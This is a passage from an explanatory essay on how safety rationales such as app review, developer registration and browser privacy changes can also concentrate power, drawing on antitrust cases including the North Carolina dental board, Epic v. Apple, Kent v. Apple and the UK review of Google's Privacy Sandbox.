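# Safety rationales for centralized control and their cost in concentrated AI power

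## How a safety rule can give one party control

Under centralized control, one party sets the terms on which everyone else may reach a product, a market or a technical resource. A company that runs an app store decides which programs phone owners can install from it, and a developer that keeps an artificial intelligence (AI) model on its own servers decides who may use the model and for what. Such a party is a gatekeeper, meaning that others need its permission to reach users, data, a model or computing power. Gatekeepers usually justify their control with a safety rationale, the claim that a restriction protects security, privacy or the public. The claim is often true, but the restriction may still give the gatekeeper power over competitors and customers. Because a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, legislators, courts and researchers now argue about how much protection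 a given restriction provides and how much power it gives the gatekeeper.

Most of the ideas in that argument come from older industries. Economists developed them by studying trucking, aluminium and liquor laws, and American courts did so in cases involving dentists, engineers and makers of boiler parts.

### From a harm to a gatekeeper

A safety rule can turn into control over other people in five steps.

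1. A harm falls on people who did not choose the risk and often could not see it.
2. Somebody with authority makes a rule against the conduct that causes the harm.
3. Enforcing the rule takes a control point, a place in the system where someone can stop a violation: a door, an app store, a server, a chip.
4. Whoever runs the control point has to judge cases, because no rule settles every case in advance.
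5. Other people come to depend on those judgments and plan their work around getting a favourable one.

A hypothetical town has one covered market hall with ten food stalls. The hall's owner rents out nine and runs the tenth. One summer, badly stored chicken from a tenant's stall makes forty customers ill, and they could not have known because it looked like any other chicken. The owner then forbids anyone to sell food in the hall without adequate refrigeration. The owner enforces the rule, being there every morning to open the hall, while the county's only health officer visits twice a year. The owner therefore also decides whether a second-hand refrigerator is adequate, and whether a newcomer may ferment a crock of broth for a week at room temperature. Remembering the forty customers, the owner takes three weeks to decide about the broth. The owner's own stall is approved in an afternoon,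 because the owner already knows its refrigerator. Within a year, the tenants have stopped proposing dishes that might take three weeks to approve, and the townspeople, who trust the hall's certificate, have stopped buying from the carts outside.

Each of those decisions can be defended, and fewer people get ill. But the owner also faces slower rivals, hears about new menus before they open, and no longer competes with the carts. The owner gains these advantages by having both discretion in applying the rule and a stall of their own. Replacing the word "adequate" with a required thermometer reading would reduce that discretion, and an inspector from the next town would have no stall to favour. Either change could be a less restrictive alternative, meaning a measure that gives comparable protection while leaving others more freedom, provided that the thermometer detects the problems the owner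 would notice and the inspector turns up.

North Carolina law has a board of eight license dentists, and six of its members must be practising dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists in the state began whitening teeth for a fee in the 1990s, and around 2003 salons and mall kiosks began doing it for less. Nearly all the complaints that then reached the board came from dentists, many of whom earned money from whitening, according to *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners* (2011), Commissioner Rosch's opinion for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency. The complaints often mentioned low prices but rarely any injury. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters to 29 providers and manufacturers, and in 2007 it began sending them in response to complaints it had not investigated. It also sent letters to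 mall operators, some of whom cancelled leases. The board had no legal power to order anyone to stop; it had to go to court or to a prosecutor. But the letters bore the board's letterhead, some recipients took them to be legally binding, and the cheaper providers left the market. The FTC rejected the board's safety defence, citing ample evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe, and the U.S. Supreme Court left the FTC's order in place in *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Examiners v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2015).

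### Necessity, pretext and mixed motive

A restriction is necessary when it prevents real harm that no less restrictive measure would prevent equally well. A safety rationale is a pretext when the real reason for the restriction is something else. A restriction has a mixed motive when it both protects people and profits the party imposing it. In the market hall, closing a stall that keeps raw chicken in a cupboard is necessary. Safety is a pretext when the owner closes a rival's stall over one cracked tile while the owner's own floor has ten. The three weeks over the broth are a case of mixed motive. A restriction can be necessary and still have a mixed motive, because whether a milder measure would work doesn't depend on who profits.

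Motives are usually mixed, partly because of who ends up at control points. The party that already runs the hall or the store has the expertise and the access, and it suffers when something goes wrong, but it also has a commercial interest there. Apple, for example, screens apps for malware and takes a commission on sales. Firms also volunteer more readily for restrictions that are profitable than for ones that would ruin them. Even a gatekeeper with purely selfish aims will look for a rationale that has some truth in it, which is not hard to find. The legal scholar Engstrom (2013) observed that a person can frame virtually any policy position as serving the public interest.

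In the dental case, the U.S. Supreme Court did not question the board members' good faith or make its ruling depend on it. The majority wrote that ethical standards and private interest can blend in ways that even the people concerned find hard to detect: "Dual allegiances are not always apparent to an actor." The Court objected to a structure in which active competitors decided who could enter their own market. It held that such a board could claim the state's exemption from antitrust law only if a state supervisor from outside the trade reviewed the substance of its decisions and could veto them. The dental board did not claim to have had such supervision. Justice Alito, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that states had staffed medical and dental boards this way since before the federal antitrust statute existed.

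The majority's reasoning applies well beyond antitrust law. A sincere owner who is alarmed by strange broth and reassured by a familiar refrigerator will make mistakes that mostly run in one direction, and an honest mistake hurts a newcomer as much as a trick does. The U.S. Supreme Court had taken a hard line on professional safety arguments once before, in a 1978 case where a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition endangered the public. The Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main US antitrust statute. That answer makes sense under a statute in which Congress had already chosen competition, but it leaves open whether low bids lead to weaker bridges.

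### Three measures of concentration

Concentration means that few parties hold a market or a capability. Its most familiar measure is market share, the fraction of sales or users a party has. Dependence measures how much others would lose if that party cut them off. Freedom to refuse measures whether they can turn down its terms and go elsewhere without an unbearable loss. A tenant who earns all their income from a stall in one market hall depends heavily on its owner, but can still refuse the owner's terms if a second hall nearby has an empty stall.

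The measures often give different results. The hall's owner sells about a tenth of the meals and decides whether the other nine stalls open. A stall might sell four-fifths of the bread in the hall but have little power, because bakeries in the street outside offer the same loaf. A party can even have power with no share at all. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a nonprofit, publishes safety codes that are only advisory, yet the U.S. Supreme Court said in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) that they have "a powerful economic influence", since many federal regulations and state and local laws incorporate them. Hydrolevel had developed a new safety device for boilers. According to a summary by the legal publisher Quimbee, the man who asked the society whether the device met its code was a vice president of a competing firm and vice chairman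 of the subcommittee that set standards for such products.

A company can also become dependent on a vendor it chose freely. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that builds a vendor's AI system into its work and then faces a switching cost, s. If the system does harm and the company can prove it, the company recovers part of its loss, but that part is proportional to 1/(1 + s). At s = 9, the company can recover only a tenth of what it could if switching were free. As s rises, the company monitors the system less, less evidence of harm comes to light, and the vendor has less reason to prevent harm. With illustrative values and no independent audits, the modelled probability of harm is 0.27 at s = 1 and 0.37 at s = 9. These figures are not empirical estimates. The equations do not include the vendor's market share, so the effect in the model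 does not depend on the vendor dominating the market.

### Who gains from a costly rule

A firm that wants to weaken a competitor can sell below cost, but then it loses money for as long as the fight lasts. The economists Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, described a cheaper method, which is to make the competitor's costs go up. The gain comes at once, the competitor need not go out of business, and a compulsory product standard can exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. The article *Exclusion and Antitrust* gives as a classic example the allegation that in 1914 the aluminium maker Alcoa contracted with electric utilities to withhold power from its rivals. That is a case of foreclosure: using control of an input that rivals need to weaken them in another market. Salop and Scheffman's formal model has one leading firm and a fringe of small ones.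 A measure that adds $\Delta MC_F$ to the fringe's cost of making one more unit, and $\Delta AC_D$ to the leader's average cost, pays the leader if

$$\Delta AC_D < \frac{\Delta MC_F}{1+\dfrac{\varepsilon}{(1-\sigma)\,\varepsilon_S}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the leader's market share, $\varepsilon$ is the strength with which buyers cut back when the price rises, and $\varepsilon_S$ is the strength with which the small firms expand. The right-hand side is the amount by which the price can rise without costing the leader a sale. Suppose inspections cost the nine tenants an extra euro a meal, the owner's stall sells a tenth of the meals, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon_S$ is 1. The price can then rise by 64 cents, and the owner gains if inspection adds less than that to the stall's own costs. If the owner sold six-tenths of the meals the figure would be 44 cents, so a small share does not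 rule the method out, though it leaves fewer meals to profit from. Salop and Scheffman (1987), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, likewise found that the method does not necessarily require market power in the classical sense. The inequality assumes that the measure leaves demand unchanged. If inspections make people readier to eat in the hall, customers too may come out ahead, even at the higher price.

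Governments run control points as well. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which works primarily for the industry's benefit. He reasoned that an industry with political influence will often prefer a barrier against newcomers to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new firms and have to be shared with them. One of his examples was the limits on truck size and weight that every American state had by the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farms had many trucks, where railways specialised in long hauls and had less to fear from trucks, and where the roads were good. Honest concern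 for the roads would also lead to looser limits where roads were good, so his figures fit a mixed motive at least as well as a selfish one. Later writers called what Stigler described regulatory capture, a phrase that his article never uses, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

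Regulatory capture would be hard to sustain if the industry were a rule's only supporter. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle recalled reviewing proposed federal regulations and being surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the costly ones, and sometimes feared that he would succeed in getting rid of them. His explanation is named after two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws publicly, out of conviction. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they remove legal competition one day a week. Regulators also like uniform rules, which are easy to enforce and leave them fewer decisions to get wrong. This helps explain why rules are often blunter than the danger requires. Yandle's example is a requirement that petrochemical plants cut emissions by the same percentage at every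 stack, when a target for the whole plant would have achieved as much for far less money. The bootleggers' support is not evidence for or against the Baptists' view of drink.

### The opposite mistake

Suppose the tenants revolt and the owner stops inspecting, so the ten stallholders now judge their own refrigerators. Each saves money by skimping a little, while an outbreak would harm the other nine and, above all, the customers. One careless stall can make forty people ill, however careful the rest are. When one party's carelessness is enough to cause the harm, dispersed control protects people only as well as the least careful party does.

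A company's profit from a fear is a good reason to check whether the fear is justified, but it doesn't show that the fear is false. Readers of Stigler and Yandle can easily forget this and treat every safety rationale as a pretext. A 2024 essay from Chatham House, a London policy institute, comes close to doing so. It makes a serious case that closed AI development could leave a few companies in control of a powerful technology, and it reports critics' suspicion that developers closed their models partly to protect their market value. But it also dismisses most fears about AI as "uncertain, extrapolated and exaggerated" without examining them one by one, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

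Carpenter and Moss think that observers diagnose capture much too readily. To establish it, they require a statement of the public interest that evidence could disprove, a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry, and deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused the shift. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule proves little, because any rule benefits somebody. They ask for proof of intent because they want to know whether capture has happened, whereas the Supreme Court was not interested in intent because it wanted a safeguard in place before anyone could know whether capture had happened.

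Moss and Carpenter also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefit without cancelling it. They suspect that strong capture is far less common, though their evidence is case studies, mostly of American agencies. If they are right, abolishing a captured rule would usually make the public worse off. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) includes a similar argument, that the evidence of political distortion is overwhelming but regulation is not always worse than the problem it addresses.

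*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, summarises two cases from the economist Sam Peltzman in which a rule may do good on balance and still burden small firms most. The US Food and Drug Administration requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, which large, established companies can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but the cost of complying with them led many smaller banks to exit. These effects don't prove that the rules were a mistake. Judging the drug rules, for instance, would require a formal comparison of the dangerous drugs they kept from patients with the useful ones that small firms never developed.

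## App store review

In most of the world, an iPhone owner can install ordinary apps only from Apple's App Store. Apple decides which apps the store carries, takes a commission of up to 30% on digital purchases inside them, and offers its own apps and services there. Courts have taken sworn evidence about which parts of this control protect people and which make money for Apple.

### What each layer stops

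Apple protects the iPhone from malicious software (malware) in several layers. Developers register with Apple and sign each app with a certificate Apple issues, so the phone can reject code from unknown sources and Apple can trace a bad app to an account. The operating system confines each app to its own space, a technique called sandboxing, and asks the user before the app can access the camera or photos. Automated scanners compare the app with known malware. A human reviewer checks that the app matches its description and that the permissions it requests make sense, so a tic-tac-toe game that requests health data may be rejected. Finally, Apple blocks installation from outside the App Store, so developers cannot bypass review.

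| Layer | Threat it addresses | Does it need a single store? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed code | Software from untraceable authors | No. The phone can check a signature wherever the app came from |
| Sandboxing | Apps that take data or use hardware without permission | No. The operating system does this on the phone |
| Automated scanning | Known malware | No. Apple scans Mac apps that developers distribute themselves |
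| Human review | Disguised apps, fraud, privacy abuses, unsuitable content | No, but somebody has to look at each app before it spreads |
| Store-only distribution | Apps that skip review | This is the single store. A signature granted only after review could do the same job |

Nobody seriously disputes the value of the first three layers. The legal fights have been about human review and whether it requires Apple to own the only app store.

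### The evidence in Epic v. Apple

Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 after deliberately breaking its App Store contract. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California heard sixteen days of evidence and set out her findings in the *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021).

Epic's security expert, James Mickens, argued that the operating system provides all the important protection and that app review adds only a second check. But a sandbox lets the user decide what an app can access, and users can be fooled. Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, gave the example of malware that poses as a dating app, asks for access to the user's photos, then encrypts them and demands a ransom. The user has authorised the access, and Epic did not explain how an operating system could prevent the attack, but a reviewer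 who compares the app with its description might notice the deception. The judge concluded that central distribution improves security in the narrow sense of keeping out malware, "primarily by thwarting social engineering attacks", which work by deceiving people.

The judge also accepted a weakest-link argument: if a phone can get apps from several stores, a fraudster only has to get past the laxest one. But she noted that a rival store could be stricter than Apple's, as a Disney store probably would be. Mickens thought that having many stores review apps would mean more people looking for problems. Apple's expert Aviel Rubin thought it would spread what reviewers learn across separate stores. The judge had no evidence on which effect was larger.

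Apple's case was easier to make when security was defined more broadly to include privacy, scams and offensive content. Mickens agreed that a computer cannot tell in general whether text typed into an app is private, and that system-level protections don't stop fraud. Epic pointed to scams and school-shooting games that had got through review, but these examples can't show how many more would appear without it. Apple's former head of app review put its error rate at about 15% in 2015, which the judge called relatively small. That rate looks small mainly in comparison with having no review.

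The protection had value to users and small developers as well as to Apple. In Apple's internal surveys, security and privacy mattered to between 50% and 62% of iPhone buyers in most countries. Small developers gained because people who trust the store will try an app from a company they have never heard of. Large developers that customers could find without a store were the most likely to benefit from leaving, and the judge thought they were quite likely to make money from users' data.

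The comparison with the Mac hurt Apple's case most. Mac owners can install software from outside Apple's store. Apple scans that software automatically and "notarizes" what passes, and the Mac shows a warning before opening anything that Apple has not notarized. Federighi testified that the Mac had a malware problem compared with the iPhone, and that 110 instances of malware had got past notarization in 2020. Under questioning, he acknowledged that Apple collected malware data on Macs but had no tool to collect it on iPhones, so it was unclear how he knew the relative rates. Apple had also spent years describing the Mac as safe. The judge suspected Federighi of "stretching the truth" and gave his testimony little weight.

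In any case, she reasoned, a scan that misses harmful apps shows only that scanning has limits. Apple could have its human reviewers examine and sign an app, then return it to the developer to distribute anywhere. Early documents showed that Apple had considered something similar when it designed the iPhone's software, and had treated who could distribute signed apps as a policy decision. She found that app review can be relatively independent of app distribution and that alternatives were "readily achievable".

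By those findings, store-only distribution gave real protection but was not strictly necessary. Apple still won most of the case. Epic had argued that the relevant market was Apple's own system, which would have made Apple a monopolist almost by definition, while Apple argued that it was all video games. The judge defined it as mobile game transactions. Apple had over 55% of those and extraordinarily high margins, but Epic, which had the burden of proof, had not shown other elements of an illegal monopoly, such as barriers to entry. An appeals court upheld Apple's antitrust victory in 2023, partly because Epic had not worked out how Apple would be paid for its technology under the alternatives.

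Epic also accused Apple of using review to hurt competitors, but its evidence was weak. The former head of review believed the accusation and cited Apple's rejection of Google Voice, a calling app, on what he considered a pretext. Yet he also acknowledged that Google Voice was among the first apps of its kind and that "Apple just didn't know how to respond". The judge found little objective evidence of favouritism. Her finding is consistent with a reviewer that was slow to handle unfamiliar apps and happened to compete with their developers, and it does not establish that Apple planned to block them.

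### Payments, links and a 27% fee

Apple also required developers to use its own payment system for digital goods and forbade them to direct customers to cheaper ways of paying. Rubin said that keeping all transactions in one place helps detect fraud. But Apple's system handled at most 3% of in-app purchases, so other payment companies had more transactions to learn from, and Apple left the processing to companies such as Visa. The 30% commission had even less to do with protection. Nothing in the record showed that Apple had calculated the rate from the value of its technology. The judge agreed that Apple deserved some payment but called that justification for the rate pretextual. She let the payment requirement stand for purchases inside apps. Under California's unfair competition law, however, she ordered Apple to stop blocking developers from using buttons and links to other ways of paying.

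Apple's response shows how a company can obey such an order and still block what the order was meant to allow. Judge Milan Smith (2025) described the response in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, an opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In 2023 Apple studied two plans, one with no commission but tight restrictions on the links, and the other with looser restrictions and a 27% commission. It then combined the 27% commission with the tight restrictions.

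On a ten-dollar purchase through Apple's system, the developer keeps $7.00. On the same purchase through a link, Apple would take $2.70 and card processing would cost more than 30 cents, leaving the developer less than $7.00. Apple also expected some customers to give up before completing a purchase through a link, which it called "breakage", and calculated the level at which developers would lose money by using links. If one customer in five gave up, the developer would average less than $5.60 per attempted purchase.

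A safety warning helped produce the breakage. Anyone who tapped a link saw a screen warning that Apple was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web. Apple required no such warning when apps sold physical goods, on which it takes no commission, though customers who enter a card number on a third party's payment page to buy those goods face much the same risk. Showing the warning only where Apple stood to lose a fee is good evidence that the safety rationale was a pretext, and better evidence than anything in the 2021 record on app review.

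In April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of her order and banned every commission on purchases made through links. She had come to suspect that Apple had given her a "reverse-engineered, litigation-ready justification". By the hearing in May 2024, there was no evidence that any large developer had been willing to accept the terms.

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but reversed the total ban on fees, because it would have bound Apple permanently whether or not a given fee was prohibitive. The panel let Apple show a neutral message that the customer is leaving for another site, but required it to allow developers' links at least the same size and prominence as its own payment button. It suggested that the district court let Apple charge for the costs genuinely necessary to coordinate the links and receive some compensation for technology used directly,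 but nothing for security and privacy features. Smith's opinion is not entirely consistent on this, since a few pages earlier he mentioned a reasonable fee to ensure security and privacy as one way for Apple to comply. A gatekeeper that may not charge competitors for protection has less reason to exaggerate the danger.

The litigation between Apple and Epic continues, but it does not reopen the findings on app review. In June 2026 the justices agreed to review only whether a court may punish a party for breaching the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention the conduct at issue, according to the US Supreme Court's *Apple Inc. v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026). The Court's docket for *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026) shows that Justice Kagan refused in August to suspend the lower court's proceedings and that argument is set for January 11, 2027. The district judge, as quoted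 in Apple's *Reply in Support of Application for Stay of District Court Proceedings* (2026), sees her current task as overseeing proceedings on the appropriate commission.

### The same defence before other authorities

In March 2024, the US Justice Department and a group of states brought a broader case about smartphones generally, *United States v. Apple*. They alleged that Apple uses privacy and security as an "elastic shield" that it stretches or shrinks to suit its finances. They said Apple had offered governments and certain companies more private and secure versions of app stores while denying that choice to everyone else, and had taken billions of dollars a year to make Google the default search engine when more private ones existed. Apple filed its answer in July 2025, after a judge declined to dismiss the case. It denied that it has a monopoly and defended the restrictions as design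 choices that protect users and distinguish the iPhone from its competitors.

Both accounts can be partly right. Companies ordinarily compete on security, and the Epic record contains good evidence that buyers want it. The charge of elasticity is about consistency, so one can test it by looking for cases where the same danger exists but Apple earns no revenue. The lack of a warning on physical goods is one such case. Human review of apps fits the charge less well, because Apple also reviews free apps, which made up about 80% of the store at the time of the Epic trial.

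Rachael Kent sued Apple in Britain on behalf of about 36 million people who had bought apps or digital content on its devices, claiming between £1.184 billion and £2.237 billion, or roughly £27 to £75 each. In *Dr Rachael Kent v Apple Inc. and Apple Distribution International Ltd* (2025), the three members of the Competition Appeal Tribunal unanimously found for her. They treated the distribution of iPhone apps as a separate market, which Gonzalez Rogers had refused to do for Epic. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Appeal Tribunal delivered judgement in Kent v Apple*, the tribunal found that Apple had a near-absolute monopoly in that market and that requiring distribution only through its store was an illegal exclusionary practice.

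Once dominance was established, Apple had to justify the exclusion. Citing safety, security and privacy, it argued that the restrictions were objectively necessary and that they brought efficiencies which made up for the harm to competition. Both defences failed, as Mondaq's *Dr Rachael Kent vs Apple Inc and Apple Distribution International Ltd* reports. The tribunal had found that Apple shut out rival stores and payment systems completely, and a total exclusion is hard to defend as the least restrictive way of keeping users safe. The tribunal refused Apple permission to appeal in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Apple refused permission to appeal UK ruling on app store commissions* (2025). Apple then turned to the Court of Appeal, which scheduled a combined hearing on permission and the appeal itself, as Zekaria (2026) reported that March in *Apple scheduled appeal bid to challenge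 UK class action ruling*.

The European Union had by then settled the question by statute. Its Digital Markets Act requires a short list of very large platforms to let users install apps and app stores from elsewhere. A platform may still protect the integrity of the device and its operating system, but only through measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, and it must justify them. Epic lost in the United States despite a finding that milder alternatives were achievable. Under the European rule, that finding would count heavily against Apple.

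Apple opened the iPhone to other stores in the EU in March 2024, under a model much like the one Gonzalez Rogers had described. It notarizes every app, wherever it is sold, through an automated scan and a human check against a shorter list of rules than the App Store applies. It also charged a fee, initially 50 euro cents for each first annual installation beyond a million. In February 2025 an alternative store, AltStore PAL, began to carry an app for browsing pornography that Apple's own store would have refused. Apple had notarized the app but complained publicly about having to allow it. The case shows that review for malware can be separated from review for taste. It doesn't show whether people in the EU now encounter more scams.

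### Malware inside and outside official stores

Most figures on whether one app store is safer than many come from companies with a commercial interest in the answer. In the Epic trial, Apple relied on a 2020 report from Nokia, which sells security software to phone networks. The report attributed Android's higher malware rate to disguised apps in third-party stores. The district court declined to decide whether Android was less secure overall, because Android differed in other ways that could affect infections, including weaker sandboxing. Another exhibit, from the security firm PurpleSec, claimed that 98% of cyberattacks rely on social engineering, but that figure covers attacks of every kind and is weak evidence about phones.

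Android users have always been able to sideload apps, meaning install them from outside Google's store. daily.dev's *Android developer verification rolling out to all developers* reports Google's claim that malware is 90 times more prevalent in sideloaded sources than on Google Play. Google has an interest in this comparison because it runs the store that looks safer. The ratio also mixes the effect of the source with the effect of the people who use it, because someone looking for a pirated game on an unknown website would face more risk under any rules.

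*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (2021), an academic study by Platon Kotzias, Juan Caballero and Leyla Bilge, found a much smaller gap for rival stores. It analysed a security vendor's logs of 7.9 million apps on 12 million Android devices from June to September 2019. Two of the three researchers worked for the security company NortonLifeLock, which also has an interest in the subject, though not in Google Play's reputation. They traced which program had installed each app and counted the unwanted ones, including malware and milder nuisances such as aggressive advertising software. Google Play accounted for 87% of all installations and 67% of unwanted ones, while alternative stores accounted for 5.7% of all installations and just over 10% of unwanted ones. An installation from an alternative store was therefore a little more than twice as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Direct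 downloads from the web were rare and riskier still.

Even so, most of the unwanted software came through the official store, because most software did. The study's figures and Google's ratio aren't directly comparable, since they count different things in different years, but the gap between two and ninety suggests that "outside the official store" is too broad a category to regulate as one, since it includes both Samsung's store and links texted by strangers.

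### Android's register of developers

Google is changing the rules for installing Android apps from outside its store. It announced in August 2025 that developers must prove their identity and register their apps, even if they never use Google Play (Google, 2025). The rule applies on certified devices, which Google has approved to carry its apps and which include most Android phones outside China. Under this rule, Google checks the developer's identity but not the app's content. This is milder than Apple's review and is meant to stop a narrower threat, which is fraudsters who get caught and quickly return under another name.

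The first phase was also narrower than the announcement. Google had said that any app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand would have to come from a verified developer by September 2026. When the rule took effect on September 30, it covered seven participating stores, run by Google, Honor, OPPO, Samsung, Transsion, vivo and Xiaomi (Google, *Android developer verification*). Users could still sideload an unregistered app through a deliberately slower procedure (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The global rollout begins in January 2027 and, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026), will extend to every source of apps.

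Simons (2026) reports in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* that the slower procedure includes a 24-hour wait. The delay suits the threat fairly well, because a caller who has frightened someone into installing a fake banking app has to keep that person frightened until the next day, while an enthusiast who wants an unusual program only has to wait. Developers can also install unregistered apps from a connected computer, and Google lets students, teachers and hobbyists share an app with up to 20 devices without a government identity document or a fee.

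Opponents, organised as Keep Android Open, object that developers will have to register with Google, sign its contract, pay, and hand over government identification even to reach people who never chose Google's store. Their campaign material wrongly describes the block on unregistered apps as having "no opt-out", since users can get around it through the 24-hour procedure. Their objection about dependence on Google is harder to dismiss. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, many written by volunteers, has called the rule an "existential threat". It could offer unregistered apps only to people prepared to wait a day, and some developers of privacy tools have good reasons to stay anonymous.

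Google's motives are mixed, since it loses goodwill when users are defrauded but may gain Google Play customers when people give up on sideloading. It could have left the register to an independent body, much as internet domain names are spread among many registrars, and only made the phone check the entry. Instead, Google holds the register. Until now, a developer expelled from Google Play could carry on in another store. From 2027, if Google also cancels the registration, the slow procedure will apply to the developer's apps in every store.

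## Privacy limits on tracking in browsers and phones

App review lets a gatekeeper decide which programs reach people. The maker of a browser or a phone's operating system also decides what websites or apps can learn about the person using them, and it can cut off that information to protect privacy. Google and Apple both set out to do this, and competition authorities asked whether the change would also shift business to them from their competitors.

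A cookie is a short piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads on the next visit, for instance to keep the visitor logged in. A news page also loads adverts and images from other companies' servers, and those companies can store their own cookies, known as third-party cookies. An advertising company with a small element on a thousand sites can read the same cookie on all of them, so it can list the pages that one browser has visited. Phones have an equivalent, the advertising identifier, a number that identifies the device and that apps can read. Both let a shoe shop advertise to people who looked at its shoes yesterday and find out whether they came back to buy. They also let companies that most people have never heard of compile records of what someone reads about illness or debt.

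A small advertising company can read these signals as well as Google can. When a browser maker removes one, every company loses it, but some need it less. A firm that runs a search engine, a video site or an app store can still collect first-party data, meaning data about its users from its own services. If that firm also makes the browser, it designs the signal's replacement, and its competitors have to build their businesses on that design.

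### Google's plan for Chrome

In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools to let its Chrome browser drop third-party cookies without ending targeted advertising. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (Grib, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the browser holds a person's profile and releases only limited or deliberately blurred information. One tool, Topics, inferred a few broad interests from recent browsing and gave some of them to advertisers, occasionally mixing in random noise. Protected Audience handled adverts from sites a person had already visited. A shoe shop, for example, could add a visitor to an "interest group" stored in the browser. When the visitor later opened a news page, Chrome ran an auction among its stored groups and fetched the winning advert. A third tool, Attribution Reporting, gave advertisers approximate reports of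 the sales that followed their adverts.

The tools protected privacy less well than they were meant to. Several earlier studies that Grib and colleagues review showed that a company could probably re-identify a person by combining Topics disclosures over time. The tools also gave Google a new form of control, because companies had to enrol with Google before using the more sensitive ones, and the browser checked their permission each time. By early 2026, 265 organisations had enrolled.

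The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) received complaints in autumn 2020 and opened an investigation in January 2021. The CMA (2025) restated its three concerns in the decision that later closed the case:

- Google could stop other companies from tracking people across websites while keeping that ability for itself.
- By moving functions such as the auction into Chrome, Google could favour its own advertising business in ways that outsiders could not inspect.
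- Google could deny Chrome users a substantial choice about how advertisers used their data.

The CMA also noted that competitors knew much less than Google about how the tools were developing and did not trust Google's stated intentions.

The CMA accepted binding commitments from Google in February 2022, ending the investigation without a finding on whether Google had broken the law. According to the CMA's *Decision to accept commitments offered by Google* (2022), Google promised not to design the tools to favour itself and not to gain an advantage by passing information from Chrome to the rest of the company. If Chrome removed a function, Google's advertising business would lose it too. Google also agreed not to combine users' data from certain sources to target or measure adverts. That promise dealt most directly with first-party data, because Google could have kept every other promise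 and still gained from what it knew about its own users.

Google also had to consult competitors, publish its test results, and give the CMA at least 60 days to intervene before it removed cookies. The commitments were to last six years. ING, a bank, monitored the promises on data use and discrimination. It had reported no breach of them by January 2025, according to the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*.

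### What the tests measured

The commitments led to a large experiment on the cost of a restriction before it took effect, which is rare in arguments about safety rationales. The CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025) reports tests from the first half of 2024, in which Chrome randomly assigned browsers covering about 10% of its traffic to labelled groups. One group, 1% of traffic, kept third-party cookies as the comparison. In the largest group, 7.5%, the cookies still worked, but testers were supposed to ignore them and use the new tools. Chrome blocked the cookies in two smaller groups, keeping the new tools in one (0.75%) and removing them in the other (0.25%). Comparing those two groups showed how much of the loss the tools recovered. Google and 24 other companies submitted reports, and 23 of the other companies' reports contained usable test results, as did Google's.

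| With the new tools replacing third-party cookies | Google's results | Other testers' results |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' revenue per advert shown | Down 27% through Google Ad Manager and 15% through AdSense | Down about 20% to 50%, with a median of 30% (ten testers) |
| Advertisers' spending | Down 14% on Display & Video 360 and 11% on Google Ads | Down 42%, 60% and 67% (three testers) |
| Revenue from adverts on Google's own sites | Down by up to 10% on Search and by 10% to 20% on YouTube | Not applicable |

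A news site that earned £100 from these adverts would have earned about £70 from showing the same number of them. The gap in advertisers' spending probably makes Google's competitors look worse off than they were, because some of them specialised in adverts that follow people after they visit a shop. When Google looked only at campaigns of that type on Display & Video 360, it found that spending there also fell by about half.

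Removing cookies hurt Google's search business least, because someone who searches for "running shoes" has already revealed what the cookie would have revealed. Without cookies, Google miscounted the sales resulting from adverts by more than 20% in only 15% of search campaigns. For adverts that people clicked on other companies' sites, it did so in over two-thirds of campaigns on two of the three products tested. YouTube's losses were larger than Search's, in the same range as those of companies that place adverts across the web. The test therefore gives some support to the CMA's first concern, though mainly because of Search, and suggests that removing cookies evenly could still have shifted advertising money towards Google.

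The tools recovered only part of the loss. One academic team put Protected Audience's contribution at about 3% of publishers' revenue per advert, and Google's data implied a recovery rate of about 11%. But the test probably underestimated how well the tools would eventually work. Few companies had adapted their systems to them, which left fewer bidders in the auctions, and Google later improved the tools. The CMA treated the results as a snapshot, with biases it could not always measure.

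### The cookies stay

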